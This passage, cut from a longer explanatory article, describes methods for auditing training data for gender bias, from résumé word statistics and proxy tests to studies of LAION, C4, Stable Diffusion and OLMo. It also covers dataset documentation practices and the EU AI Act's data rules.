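PMI = ln[0.003 / (0.03 × 0.184)] = ln(0.54) ≈ −0.61

Applicants with the word therefore made the shortlist about 54% as often as the average applicant (10% against 18.4%).

This doesn't prove that recruiters disliked the word. If all 300 résumés came from women, the fairer comparison is with other women. Recruiters shortlisted 10% of the women who used the word and 12.4% of those who didn't. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. Among women alone, the PMI is ln(0.10 / 0.12), or about −0.18, so most of the −0.61 reflects the gap between women and men that the auditor had already found. The word is still a risk, because a model could use it as a proxy for gender, as Amazon's recruiting tool reportedly did.

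PMI is unreliable for rare words. If three résumés mention falconry and one of them made the shortlist, the PMI is +0.59, almost as far from zero as the figure for "women's", but it depends on one shortlisted person. Testing many words also produces false alarms. Among 50,000 terms unrelated to shortlisting, roughly the number of terms in Amazon's tool, about 2,500 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Auditors should set a minimum count for each word, use a stricter test and read some of the résumés behind the highest and lowest scores.

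In photographs, counts of what appears together can miss differences in what people are doing. Wang and colleagues found that cosmetics, dolls and washing machines appeared disproportionately with women in OpenImages, and rugby balls, beer and bicycles with men. Organs, the musical instruments, showed no significant difference. So they also measured how close each person was to the object:

distance = distance between the two centres in the picture / √(person's area × object's area)

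Dividing by the areas roughly corrects for things far from the camera looking small and close together. By this measure, men were closer to the organs than women were. In the pictures, men were often playing them, while women were often just nearby. When Wang and colleagues checked the measure by hand on six other kinds of object, it distinguished people using the object from bystanders with 67% to 88% accuracy. Those figures somewhat overstate the measure's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same pictures.

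### Testing for proxies

The auditor can test for proxies for gender as Ceccon and colleagues did, by training a model to predict gender from the other columns. Accuracy is misleading here because a model that always predicts "man" is right for about 80% of the applicants. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by using a score that runs from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

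Suppose the score is 0.90. The auditor checks which inputs the model relied on. The word "women's" is a strong clue but a rare one, appearing on the résumés of only 300 of the 2,000 women. If the score is still 0.89 after the auditor deletes the word, most of the information about gender comes from other inputs, perhaps the names of colleges, sports and previous employers. For each strong clue, the auditor asks whether the job requires it. The auditor can replace the name of a women's college with the type of degree, but probably has to keep years of experience.

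Wang and colleagues used a similar test on images. For pictures containing the same kind of object, they used an image-recognition network to describe each scene as a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier to separate the pictures of women from those of men. With enough numbers per picture, a classifier can separate even two random sets, so they compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on shuffled gender labels. Men in sports uniforms tended to be playing outdoor sports such as baseball, while women were often indoors or in swimsuits. Men with flowers tended to be at formal events, while women with flowers tended to be in staged photographs or paintings.

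A high score shows that a model could recover gender from the data, not that it will use that information. A low score doesn't prove that gender can't be recovered, because a more powerful model might find combinations of clues that the auditor's model missed.

### Looking for degrading content

An auditor can find some problems only by reading the records or looking at the pictures. If the company's files include recruiters' notes, the auditor might search them for remarks about applicants' looks or plans to have children. A language model trained on such notes could learn to write similar remarks.

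Web collections are too large to check by eye. Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures used in object-recognition research, had racist and misogynistic slurs among its category names. The dataset's creators withdrew it after Prabhu and Birhane drew attention to the problem, according to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020). The withdrawal notice said that the collection was too large, and the 32-by-32-pixel pictures too small, for people to check easily.

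Prabhu and Birhane used software to narrow the search in ImageNet. One program scored each picture for sexual content, and another estimated the gender of the people in it. Five of the 1,000 categories stood out as both highly sexual and mostly female, including bikinis, miniskirts and bras. Reviewers then looked through the pictures and confirmed 62 as misogynistic, including photographs taken up women's skirts. The true number could be higher, because the software's results determined where the reviewers looked.

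In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images with captions. Its search page returned pornography for ordinary words connected with women, such as "aunty" and "Latina". The search program might have caused these results, so they also counted captions directly. Of 37,769 entries with "Latina" in the caption, 28% also had a word from a short list of sexual terms in the caption or web address. For "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, the figure was 34%.

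The exact percentages are doubtful. The list included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses, and if the program matched parts of words, as simple text searches do, it would have counted every "photo" as "hot". Birhane and colleagues call the method crude, and they published no such counts for words connected with men. The pictures they found are evidence that the collection contained degrading material about women, but the counts are weaker evidence of how much it contained.

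The dataset came with its own labels for sexual images, but these agreed poorly with the word list. They marked as unsafe only 918 of the 10,658 "Latina" entries that matched the list. Some of the others may have been harmless pictures, but the audit also found harmless pictures with offensive captions, which a check of the image alone would miss.

A larger web collection doesn't necessarily contain a smaller share of hateful material. Birhane and colleagues later ran software that detects misogyny and racism on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en. The rate of hateful, targeted or aggressive captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection, though still below 1%. Size may not be the cause, because the builders of the larger collection had loosened the rule for how well a caption must fit its picture. The software gave one overall score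 for misogyny and racism, so the comparison provides little evidence about women in particular.

### Checking what the filters removed

The 10,000 applications may not be all the company received. Suppose it started with 12,000 and deleted 2,000 that showed a long career break, 900 of them from women. This filter removed 31% of the women and 12% of the men, and reduced the share of women from 24% to 20%. An auditor can detect this only if the company kept the deleted records, or at least counted them.

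Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, did this check for C4, a large collection of web text used to train language models. C4's creators had discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without that rule and compared the two versions. The rule had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which held about a fifth of the text.

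Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, religion or infant care. They then calculated the PMI between the mention of a group of people and removal by the list. Mentions of sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had higher values than mentions of racial and ethnic groups. In a sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

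The list also removed writing in some dialects more often than in others. A program classified each page by the variety of English it most resembled. The list removed 42% of pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists at all.

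Whether filters remove more text about women depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to the same samples of web text and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. The figures here are for people they classed as Western.

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| A classifier for hate speech | 0.3% | 0.9% |
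| A quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| A quality filter based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

Filters for harmful content remove women at higher rates than men, as Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise, but they remove so little that the effect on the whole collection is small. By the paper's figures for all groups, the word list would lower women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the last quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. Among Western women, the occupation that harmful-content filters removed most often was pornographic actor, and some developers would want to remove such content.

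*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) also found that a common method of filtering captioned images is more likely to exclude material about LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions. *AboutMe* (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves, instead of guessing their identity from dialect, to study whose pages filters keep.

### Deciding, repairing and recording

The right fix depends on what the audit finds. If the career-break rule removed many qualified women, the company can restore their records. If the data includes too few older women, the company can collect more applications from them or avoid using the model for that group. If women still made the shortlist less often than men with the same qualifications, more applications judged by the same recruiters won't help. The company could instead have new reviewers rate a sample with names and other gender clues hidden, or train the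 model to predict something else, such as performance in a work test.

Wang and colleagues suggest filling particular gaps in image datasets, such as by collecting more pictures of women playing organs. They don't recommend equal numbers of women and men for every object, because users may disagree about whether a dataset should show the world as it is or as it should be. Sometimes it is better to remove data. ImageNet's creators judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people to be potentially offensive and planned to delete them.

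The auditor should repeat the counts after any repair, because fixing one column can distort another. This happened when Straw and Wu balanced their liver data by sex.

Finally, the auditor records the findings and methods. Prabhu and Birhane propose a one-page "dataset audit card", and theirs for ImageNet lists the number of people, their estimated ages, the programs used and the 62 misogynistic images. The company's record should also give the source and error rate of its gender labels, the standard it chose, the number of deleted applications and any checks it skipped. A later user who sees only "20% women" can't tell whether the figure came from applicants' own answers or from a program, which would have given 23% for the same applicants.

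### What newer tools can do

Early tools such as REVISE depend mainly on existing labels. *GELDA* (2023) describes a method in which a language model generates a list of what to look for in a dataset, and models that handle both images and text label the pictures. The method works best for datasets with a narrow subject, such as faces. Automatic labels also make much larger audits possible, as *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* showed.

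Text tools can now examine whole sentences as well as pairs of words. In *AI Training Sets Fair?*, Kwan and Yang (2025) scored sentences about occupations in captioned image collections. The scores tended to cluster towards one gender or the other, with nurses on the feminine side and soldiers on the masculine side.

The labelling model may have the same bias the auditor is looking for. If it labels an unclear figure in a kitchen as a woman because of the kitchen, the audit will report a link between women and kitchens that the model created. To test for this, auditors can have people label a sample of images from each type of scene with the background hidden, and then compare the model's error rates in kitchens, offices and sports fields.

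## How well dataset audits predict a model's bias

An audit of training data is useful as a warning only if the patterns it finds reappear in the trained model. Few researchers have checked whether they do, because checking requires access to both the data and the model, and companies rarely publish the data behind their commercial models. Most of the evidence comes from a few open models: CLIP and Stable Diffusion for images, and OLMo for text.

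A dataset audit can correctly predict how the share of women in a model's pictures will vary between occupations and still get the shares themselves wrong. Suppose women appear in 10% of a dataset's pictures of mechanics, 30% of its pictures of chefs and 50% of its pictures of teachers, and a model trained on it draws women 0%, 20% and 40% of the time. The correlation between data and model is 1, and an auditor who expected mechanics to come out most male was right, but a prediction that the model would match the data was 10 percentage points too high for each occupation. The correlation would still be 1 if the model drew women 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, but most of the chefs would then be women.

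### Word associations and the job market

One of the best-known studies of bias learned from text did not measure the text. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used GloVe, a set of word embeddings that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words from the web. GloVe computes each word's 300 numbers from the words that tend to appear near it. For each of 50 occupations, the researchers calculated

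score = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) / standard deviation of all these similarities

The female words included "she", "woman" and "sister". The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each US occupation in 2015. For first names that both women and men use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

Caliskan and colleagues linked the labour market to the finished GloVe embeddings, but they didn't count how often occupation words and gendered words appeared together in the training text. Most nurses are women, so web text probably mentions "nurse" near "she" more often, and GloVe probably learned the link from that text. They also mention pilot studies in which raw co-occurrence counts gave much weaker results than embeddings, because the embedding method strengthens the signal in the counts. An audit that counts co-occurrences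 could therefore find a weak link where the model has a strong one.

The pattern doesn't depend on one collection of text. A 2016 draft of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* compared GloVe with embeddings trained by another method on Google News. The two sets gave occupations similar gender scores, with a correlation of 0.88. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) developed a method to look for the sources of such biases.

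### Labelling 200 million people in web images

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Leander Girrbach and colleagues measured both the data and the models for images. They first ran software that draws a box around each person in a picture, then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because automatic gender labels matched human labels less reliably below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

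Three models that handle both images and text labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, trained a smaller classifier on most of them, and used it to label the whole collection.

The classifier correctly labeled 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, but these were fairly easy cases, since the models had agreed on them. On two other collections, its accuracy was 95% and 90%. Two people also checked 648 images. They found no case where the classifier had confused a woman with a man, but it sometimes assigned a gender to someone whose gender they considered unclear, relying on clothing when most of the body was hidden.

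About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. That overall imbalance doesn't predict how a model will portray a particular kind of person, so Girrbach and colleagues also examined more than 2,200 words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

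They compared these shares with results from two kinds of model. CLIP models measure how well a text fits an image. For each word, the researchers took its average fit with pictures of women, subtracted its average fit with pictures of men, and divided by the standard deviation, much as Caliskan and colleagues had done with words. For Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from a written prompt, they used "A picture of a" followed by the word, aimed for 100 pictures that each showed one person of clear perceived gender, and counted the women.

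| Model | Pictures used to test it | Correlation with the data | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | People from LAION-400M | 0.84 | 71% |
| CLIP | Two other collections | 0.75 and 0.80 | 57% and 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Its own output | 0.80 | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Its own output | 0.80 | 63% |

The variance explained is the square of the correlation, and it measures how much of the difference between words a straight line through the data can account for. If it is 64%, the typical prediction error is still 60% (the square root of 0.36) of what it would be without the dataset counts. For example, if the share of women in a model's pictures varies between words with a standard deviation of 30 points, an auditor who knew only the average would typically be wrong by about 30 points, and one who used the counts by about 18. An 18-point error is small enough to pick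 out the words most likely to produce skewed pictures, but too large to predict what share of sailors will be women.

Even this overstates what an auditor could do before training, because the researchers fitted the line to finished models. An auditor with a new dataset would have to use a line fitted to an earlier model and assume that it still applied. The results were similar across 12 CLIP models, so the line may apply to other models of the same type.

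The audit also found a pattern that disadvantages men, who appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their overall share of the images would suggest. This matches earlier research in which CLIP models sometimes placed pictures of men in crime-related categories.

### What the rest of the variation may be

Between 29% and 43% of the variation in these tests remains unexplained. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of the unexplained variation comes from indirect links. For example, the word "sailor" might seldom appear with a visible person but often appear near "navy", whose pictures mostly show men, so a model could learn to associate sailors with men through "navy". How the training program samples the data might also matter, but testing that would require training CLIP from scratch.

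Some of the remainder is probably measurement error. If a model draws women half the time, the number of women in 100 pictures typically varies by about five through chance alone. In addition, the audit examined LAION-400M, but Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger dataset that the researchers expected to be similar.

Labelling errors can also inflate the fit. InternVL3-2B, one of the three models that helped to label the training images, also labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures. If it tends to label anyone in a hard hat as a man, both counts will be skewed toward men, and the data will seem to predict the model's bias better than it does.

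A close fit between bias in the data and bias in the model is still a correlation, so it doesn't prove that changing the data would change the model's bias by the amount the fitted line implies. Retraining the model on altered data can test that, as the pronoun-swap experiment did for text.

Some systems have other possible sources of bias that word counts would miss. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines speech translation, where a model may have to choose a grammatical gender for the speaker. It compares the gender a model favors for each term with the one more common in its training data. It also considers whether the choice comes from the sound of the speaker's voice or from tendencies in the text-generating part of the model that don't depend on the recording.

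### Which captions to count

Even with good data, auditors can mispredict a model's bias if they count the wrong part of the data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that women made up 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images but only 10% of those in the images it generated, which looks like strong bias amplification.

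The difference came from the captions. People often mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. Women made up 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions stated a gender and 10% of the engineers in the other pictures. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't state a gender either, and the share of women in the model's output matched the 10%.

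Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts and compared them with up to 500 training images. Amplification here means how much further the women's share is from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training images. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
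|---|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| The same, without those that state a gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Worded like the prompts and stating no gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Random captions that mention the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| The same, without those that state a gender | The same captions | 2.05 |

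Choosing similarly worded captions helped partly because a word can have several meanings. Randomly chosen captions containing "president" sometimes referred to the heads of companies and sports teams, while the model's pictures for the short prompts looked like heads of state. Captions worded like the prompts mostly came with pictures of world leaders.

The figure of 0.68 makes the model look slightly less biased than it is. When a caption says "female mechanic", a model that draws a woman is only following the prompt, and Stable Diffusion matched the stated gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is a better guide to what the model does when the prompt doesn't state a gender.

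After both kinds of matching, amplification remained for some prompts, at 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Rewording a prompt can even reverse the result. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so no single prediction from the dataset could be right for both. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with part of a CLIP model whose training data isn't public, so Seshadri and colleagues couldn't measure what that part contributes.

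The averages also exclude occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated ones. An auditor would have predicted the wrong direction for these occupations, so the averages can't show how often audits make that mistake.

Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time, but the matching suggests that much of the skew in the pictures was already in the data, in the captions that don't mention gender. It also suggests that auditors should count those captions separately. Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions together, which may account for part of the variation that their fitted line left unexplained.

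### From a text collection to a language model

The closest equivalent for text is a study of OLMo, *How Far Can Bias Go?* Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the collection of about three trillion words and word fragments on which the first OLMo was trained. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. For most occupations, the female share in the text was also lower than women's share of workers in US labour statistics.

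The researchers then had OLMo 7B continue sentences such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". They asked two post-trained versions to describe people in the same occupations and collected over three million responses in total. They counted a response only if all its gendered words referred to one gender.

In the base model, which had only been pre-trained, bias in the training data correlated strongly with bias in the output for every prompt type and sampling setting. But the level of bias in the output varied with the prompt type and sampling setting, and post-training changed it much more.

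| | Average distance from a 50/50 split (points) | Average change in women's share from Dolma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 25 | – |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 35 | −8.5 |
| After training on example answers | 21 | +10.5 |
| After further training on preferences | 25 | +27.1 |

The base model amplified the bias in its data. Women's share fell most in farming, fishing and forestry (by 15.7 points) and in installation and repair (by 14.1), and rose only in cleaning. Some of this amplification may be the effect Seshadri and colleagues found with captions, since Thaler and colleagues compared neutral prompts with sentences of all kinds.

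On average, the final model was as far from a 50/50 split as Dolma, but mostly in the opposite direction. In architecture and engineering, the paper's figures imply that women's share rose from about 19% in the data to about 70% in the final model. Even a perfect audit of Dolma would have badly mispredicted the bias of the version people were meant to use.

The old pattern partly remained. In the final model, women's share was 51.8 percentage points higher than in Dolma for the life and social sciences, but only 7.1 points higher for installation and repair, a field people strongly associate with men. The correlation between Dolma and the post-trained models was low to moderate.

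Thaler and colleagues looked for the cause in the post-training data. The gendered associations in its example answers were 61% male and 39% female, a more balanced split than Dolma's, which may explain part of the first rise. But the answers still leaned male, so they can't easily explain why the final model over-represented women in most occupations.

The preference data offers a better explanation. It pairs preferred answers with rejected ones, and training makes a model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones and less likely to give answers like the rejected ones. Both sets featured more men than women, but the average imbalance was 12.8% among preferred answers and 20.4% among rejected ones. Because the imbalance was larger among the rejected answers, training could push a model towards women. An auditor of preference data should therefore compare the two sets, because a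 count of the whole collection would suggest a push towards men.

The researchers tried temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7 and two rules that exclude improbable words, but these sampling settings and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in how often the models wrote about women. Judging by the kitchen example, a lower temperature should exaggerate a model's preference, but 0.7 is not very low.

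The prompts changed along with the models, which weakens the comparison. The base model continued unfinished sentences, while the post-trained versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". Wording mattered a lot for pictures of attorneys, so some of the shift between the base model and the others could come from the prompts.

### Fine-tuning data that pointed the other way

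In a newer study, an audit of post-training data more clearly failed to predict a model's bias. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 as a base model and after each of three further training stages, which used example answers, then preferences, and finally tasks whose answers a program can check.

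At each stage, the researchers asked for short stories about a worker with a given occupation and level of education but no stated gender. They collected 9,600 stories about 15 occupations and had another model identify the main character's gender. That model had correctly identified the gender in 90.5% of stories whose prompts stated it.

The results are odds, meaning the chance that the character is a woman divided by the chance that the character is a man. The last column shows what these odds would mean for an occupation in which the base model chose women half the time.

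| Stage | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Share of women, if the base model's was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Preferences | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

If the base model chose women 10% of the time for an occupation, applying the final odds ratio would raise their share to about 26%.

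The 2.1 million example answers gave little indication of this shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, making up about 52% of the total. For most of the 15 occupations, the answers that mentioned the occupation usually described a man. An auditor would have predicted a slight shift towards women from the first count, but a shift towards men from the second. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the size of the shift.

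The failure may be less complete than it looks because this study, like the one by Thaler and colleagues, did not give every model version the same kind of prompt. The base model continued a first-person description, while the later versions followed an instruction to write about someone, and the largest jump in the odds coincides with that change. The last three versions got the same instructions, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14 is uncertain.

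The researchers also counted words only in the example answers, not in the data for the two later stages or the pre-training text. For nearly all of the 84 occupations in a wider check, the base model already chose women at a higher rate than their share of workers in US labour statistics, so some of the final model's preference must have come from before post-training.

Perhaps the count covered the wrong part of the data, as happens with captions. The most relevant examples might be answers that invent a character when the user hasn't mentioned a gender. If most of those characters were women, a count of every "he" and "she" in two million answers could easily hide it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

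As with the first OLMo, the differences between occupations persisted. Averaged over all four stages, the odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times the odds for an artist, and the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of the artist's. An auditor who predicted only that carpenters would be the most male would have been right at every stage.

Temperature had a larger effect in this study than in the earlier one, perhaps because Gadhia and colleagues tested values from 0.2 to 1.0. Their estimate implies that raising it across this range cut the odds of a model choosing a woman by about 60%. This fits the kitchen example, since these models were often more likely to choose women.

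Post-training also changed the stories in ways that a count of gendered words couldn't have predicted. When the prompt stated the gender, stories about men were much more varied in content than the base model's after every stage. Stories about women were only slightly more varied after the first stage and not significantly more varied after the later two.

### Whether prediction needs a theory

Some researchers think results like these will remain hard to predict until the field understands training better. In *Position*, an opinion paper presented at a machine-learning conference, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly repair models after training instead of asking why a fault developed. On fairness, they say no theory yet links a dataset's characteristics to the model's behaviour, so developers try to reduce bias by trial and error.

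Gender bias has no equivalent of scaling laws, the formulas that estimate a language model's final training error from its size and the computing power available. Developers use these formulas to plan expensive training runs and to notice when one is going wrong.

Biderman and colleagues use the test case of an image generator that should draw women in each profession as often as US labour statistics record them. They say that matching the share of women in the training data to those statistics is not enough, and that no known training method gives the desired result.

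They cite Seshadri and colleagues in support, but that study can also support a more hopeful view. The gender balance of Stable Diffusion's images came within about two percentage points of its training data on average when the prompts were training captions that didn't state a gender. A developer might therefore get close to a target by setting the right gender balance among training images whose captions resemble users' prompts. Seshadri and colleagues suggest a similar approach, rewriting captions to reflect how people use the model, but they didn't train a model to test it.

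The objection that no theory exists is also stronger against designing a dataset than against auditing one. To design a dataset, a developer must know what share of women in the data will produce a given share in the output. An audit can be useful if it only lists the occupations most likely to be skewed in the output, and the counts by Girrbach and colleagues can provide that list for image models. Biderman and colleagues accept that a curve fitted to past models can predict a result, but they object that it explains nothing. This matters in practice because a developer can't tell from the curve when it will stop working. For example, a curve fitted to base models would have failed for the post-trained versions of OLMo.

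Some engineers object to the programme Biderman and colleagues propose because they think testing and repair are enough as long as systems keep improving. Some safety researchers think it impractical to wait for a theory while companies are releasing models. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick repairs are often necessary, but argue that they tend to be fragile. Their example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men as chief executives. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "female" to users' prompts without telling them. A repair like this also prevents auditors from predicting the system's bias from its dataset, because it changes the pictures without changing the data or the weights.

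*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes an attempt to predict unintended behaviour before training by running the proposed training data through the model and examining the model's internal numbers. In one test, the data looked harmless but carried a hidden preference for New York City. As the two models in the test processed more of this text, their internal numbers gave the city a higher probability than with ordinary text. Such a method might detect indirect links that a count of co-occurrences misses, but the test involved a preference for a city, not gender bias.

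## Whether developers audit datasets, and what the law requires

There seems to be no reliable count of how many developers check a dataset for gender bias before training a model on it. Companies do this work in private, if they do it at all. Indirect evidence from dataset documentation, surveys of practitioners and company disclosures suggests that thorough checks are uncommon.

### What dataset documentation records

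In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In the datasheet, the dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. One question is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender, and if so, how the creators identified them and how large each one is. An auditor can learn from a full answer how many women the dataset includes and where the gender labels came from. Sony AI, for instance, explains in its datasheet for FHIBE that participants stated their own pronouns.

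Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, asks for a similar document called a dataset card. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed 7,433 of these cards and found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The low figure for unused datasets is less worrying because a badly documented dataset does little harm if nobody uses it.

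But a section that contains text can still leave out what an auditor needs. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards. With partial answers counted, the section describing the dataset was 68% complete and the one on its structure was 67% complete. The section on how the dataset was created was 17% complete, and the one on considerations for using it, where the template asks about bias, was 9% complete. Only 18% of the cards documented who produced the source data. Neither study reports how many cards give the number of women in the dataset.

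Model documentation is also uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a sample of 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered the model's design, computing needs and test results, but only about 60% listed uses to avoid.

### Who checks the data

In the best-known study of practitioners, from 2019, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed 267. Most interviewees thought data collection was the best place to fix unfairness, while researchers at the time were mainly proposing changes to algorithms. But many teams didn't know the gender or race of the people in their data, so they couldn't make basic comparisons between groups.

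*Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a 2020 review of 18 companies that sell software for testing job applicants. The companies differed widely in how they validated their tests and how much attention they paid to gaps between groups. The review relied partly on the companies' public claims, so some may have done more than they disclosed.

Gender labels are still often missing. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. Gender was missing for 52% of the 3.4 million people in the records, who applied between 2018 and 2022. The employers that hired pymetrics decided whether it could ask applicants for such details, so even a company that wants to check for bias may depend on its customers for the information.

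### What leading AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies they hadn't scored before. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed.

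Twenty of the 100 questions concern data. They cover its sources, size, languages and subject areas, how the company processed it, and whether outsiders can access it. None covers how many women and men appear in the data or what it associates with them. A company could therefore answer every question about the data's properties without disclosing anything about gender. Two of the questions would still help an auditor indirectly, because they ask whether any third party has direct access to the data and whether the company describes it well enough for someone else to recreate it.

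Without that access, outsiders can't count how often "engineer" appears near "she", check whose pages a filter removed, or compare the preferred and rejected answers that a company used in post-training. They can only test the finished model. Publishing a model's weights doesn't give them this access. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their models, but the three companies averaged only 30 points in the index.

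### The European Union's rules on training data

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law requiring developers to examine their data. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates.

Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of these systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce such biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article doesn't mention gender, but fundamental rights in the EU include equality between women and men.

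The duty covers much of what a good audit would check. It includes labelling and cleaning, so the company with the résumé model would have to consider its rule about career breaks. It also includes assumptions about what the data measures, such as the assumption that recruiters shortlisted the best applicants. But Article 10 doesn't set a method, or specify how many women make a dataset representative or how large a gap in the labels a developer may leave. It also doesn't require developers to publish what they find.

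These duties haven't started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the change partly to delays in writing the technical standards that would help developers comply.

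If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the start date, the rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without a review of its data. It is unclear whether retraining such a tool on new applicants would count as a significant design change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

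Developers have often worried that privacy law stops them from collecting the data they need to check for bias. EU law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Sex and gender are not among these categories, so a count of women falls under the ordinary privacy rules, but counting Black women separately requires data about race, which is specially protected.

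A new Article 4a, which replaces a narrower rule, lets developers use these categories to find and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. They must restrict access to the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They also can't let other parties access it, which seems to rule out giving it to an independent auditor. The deletion rule could make it hard to repeat the check later. The permission already applies, and it also covers employers that use high-risk systems and developers of other kinds of AI, though Article 4a doesn't oblige either of these groups to check for bias.

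A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model can't examine the model's pre-training text if it has never seen it. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the builder needs to comply. It is still uncertain how much the builder will learn about that text.

Companies that make general-purpose models must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to be broad rather than technically detailed, and one of its main purposes is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. An auditor can use it to learn which large collections a company used and then examine any that are public, but can't use a list of sources to count the women in a dataset.

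### New York City's test of results

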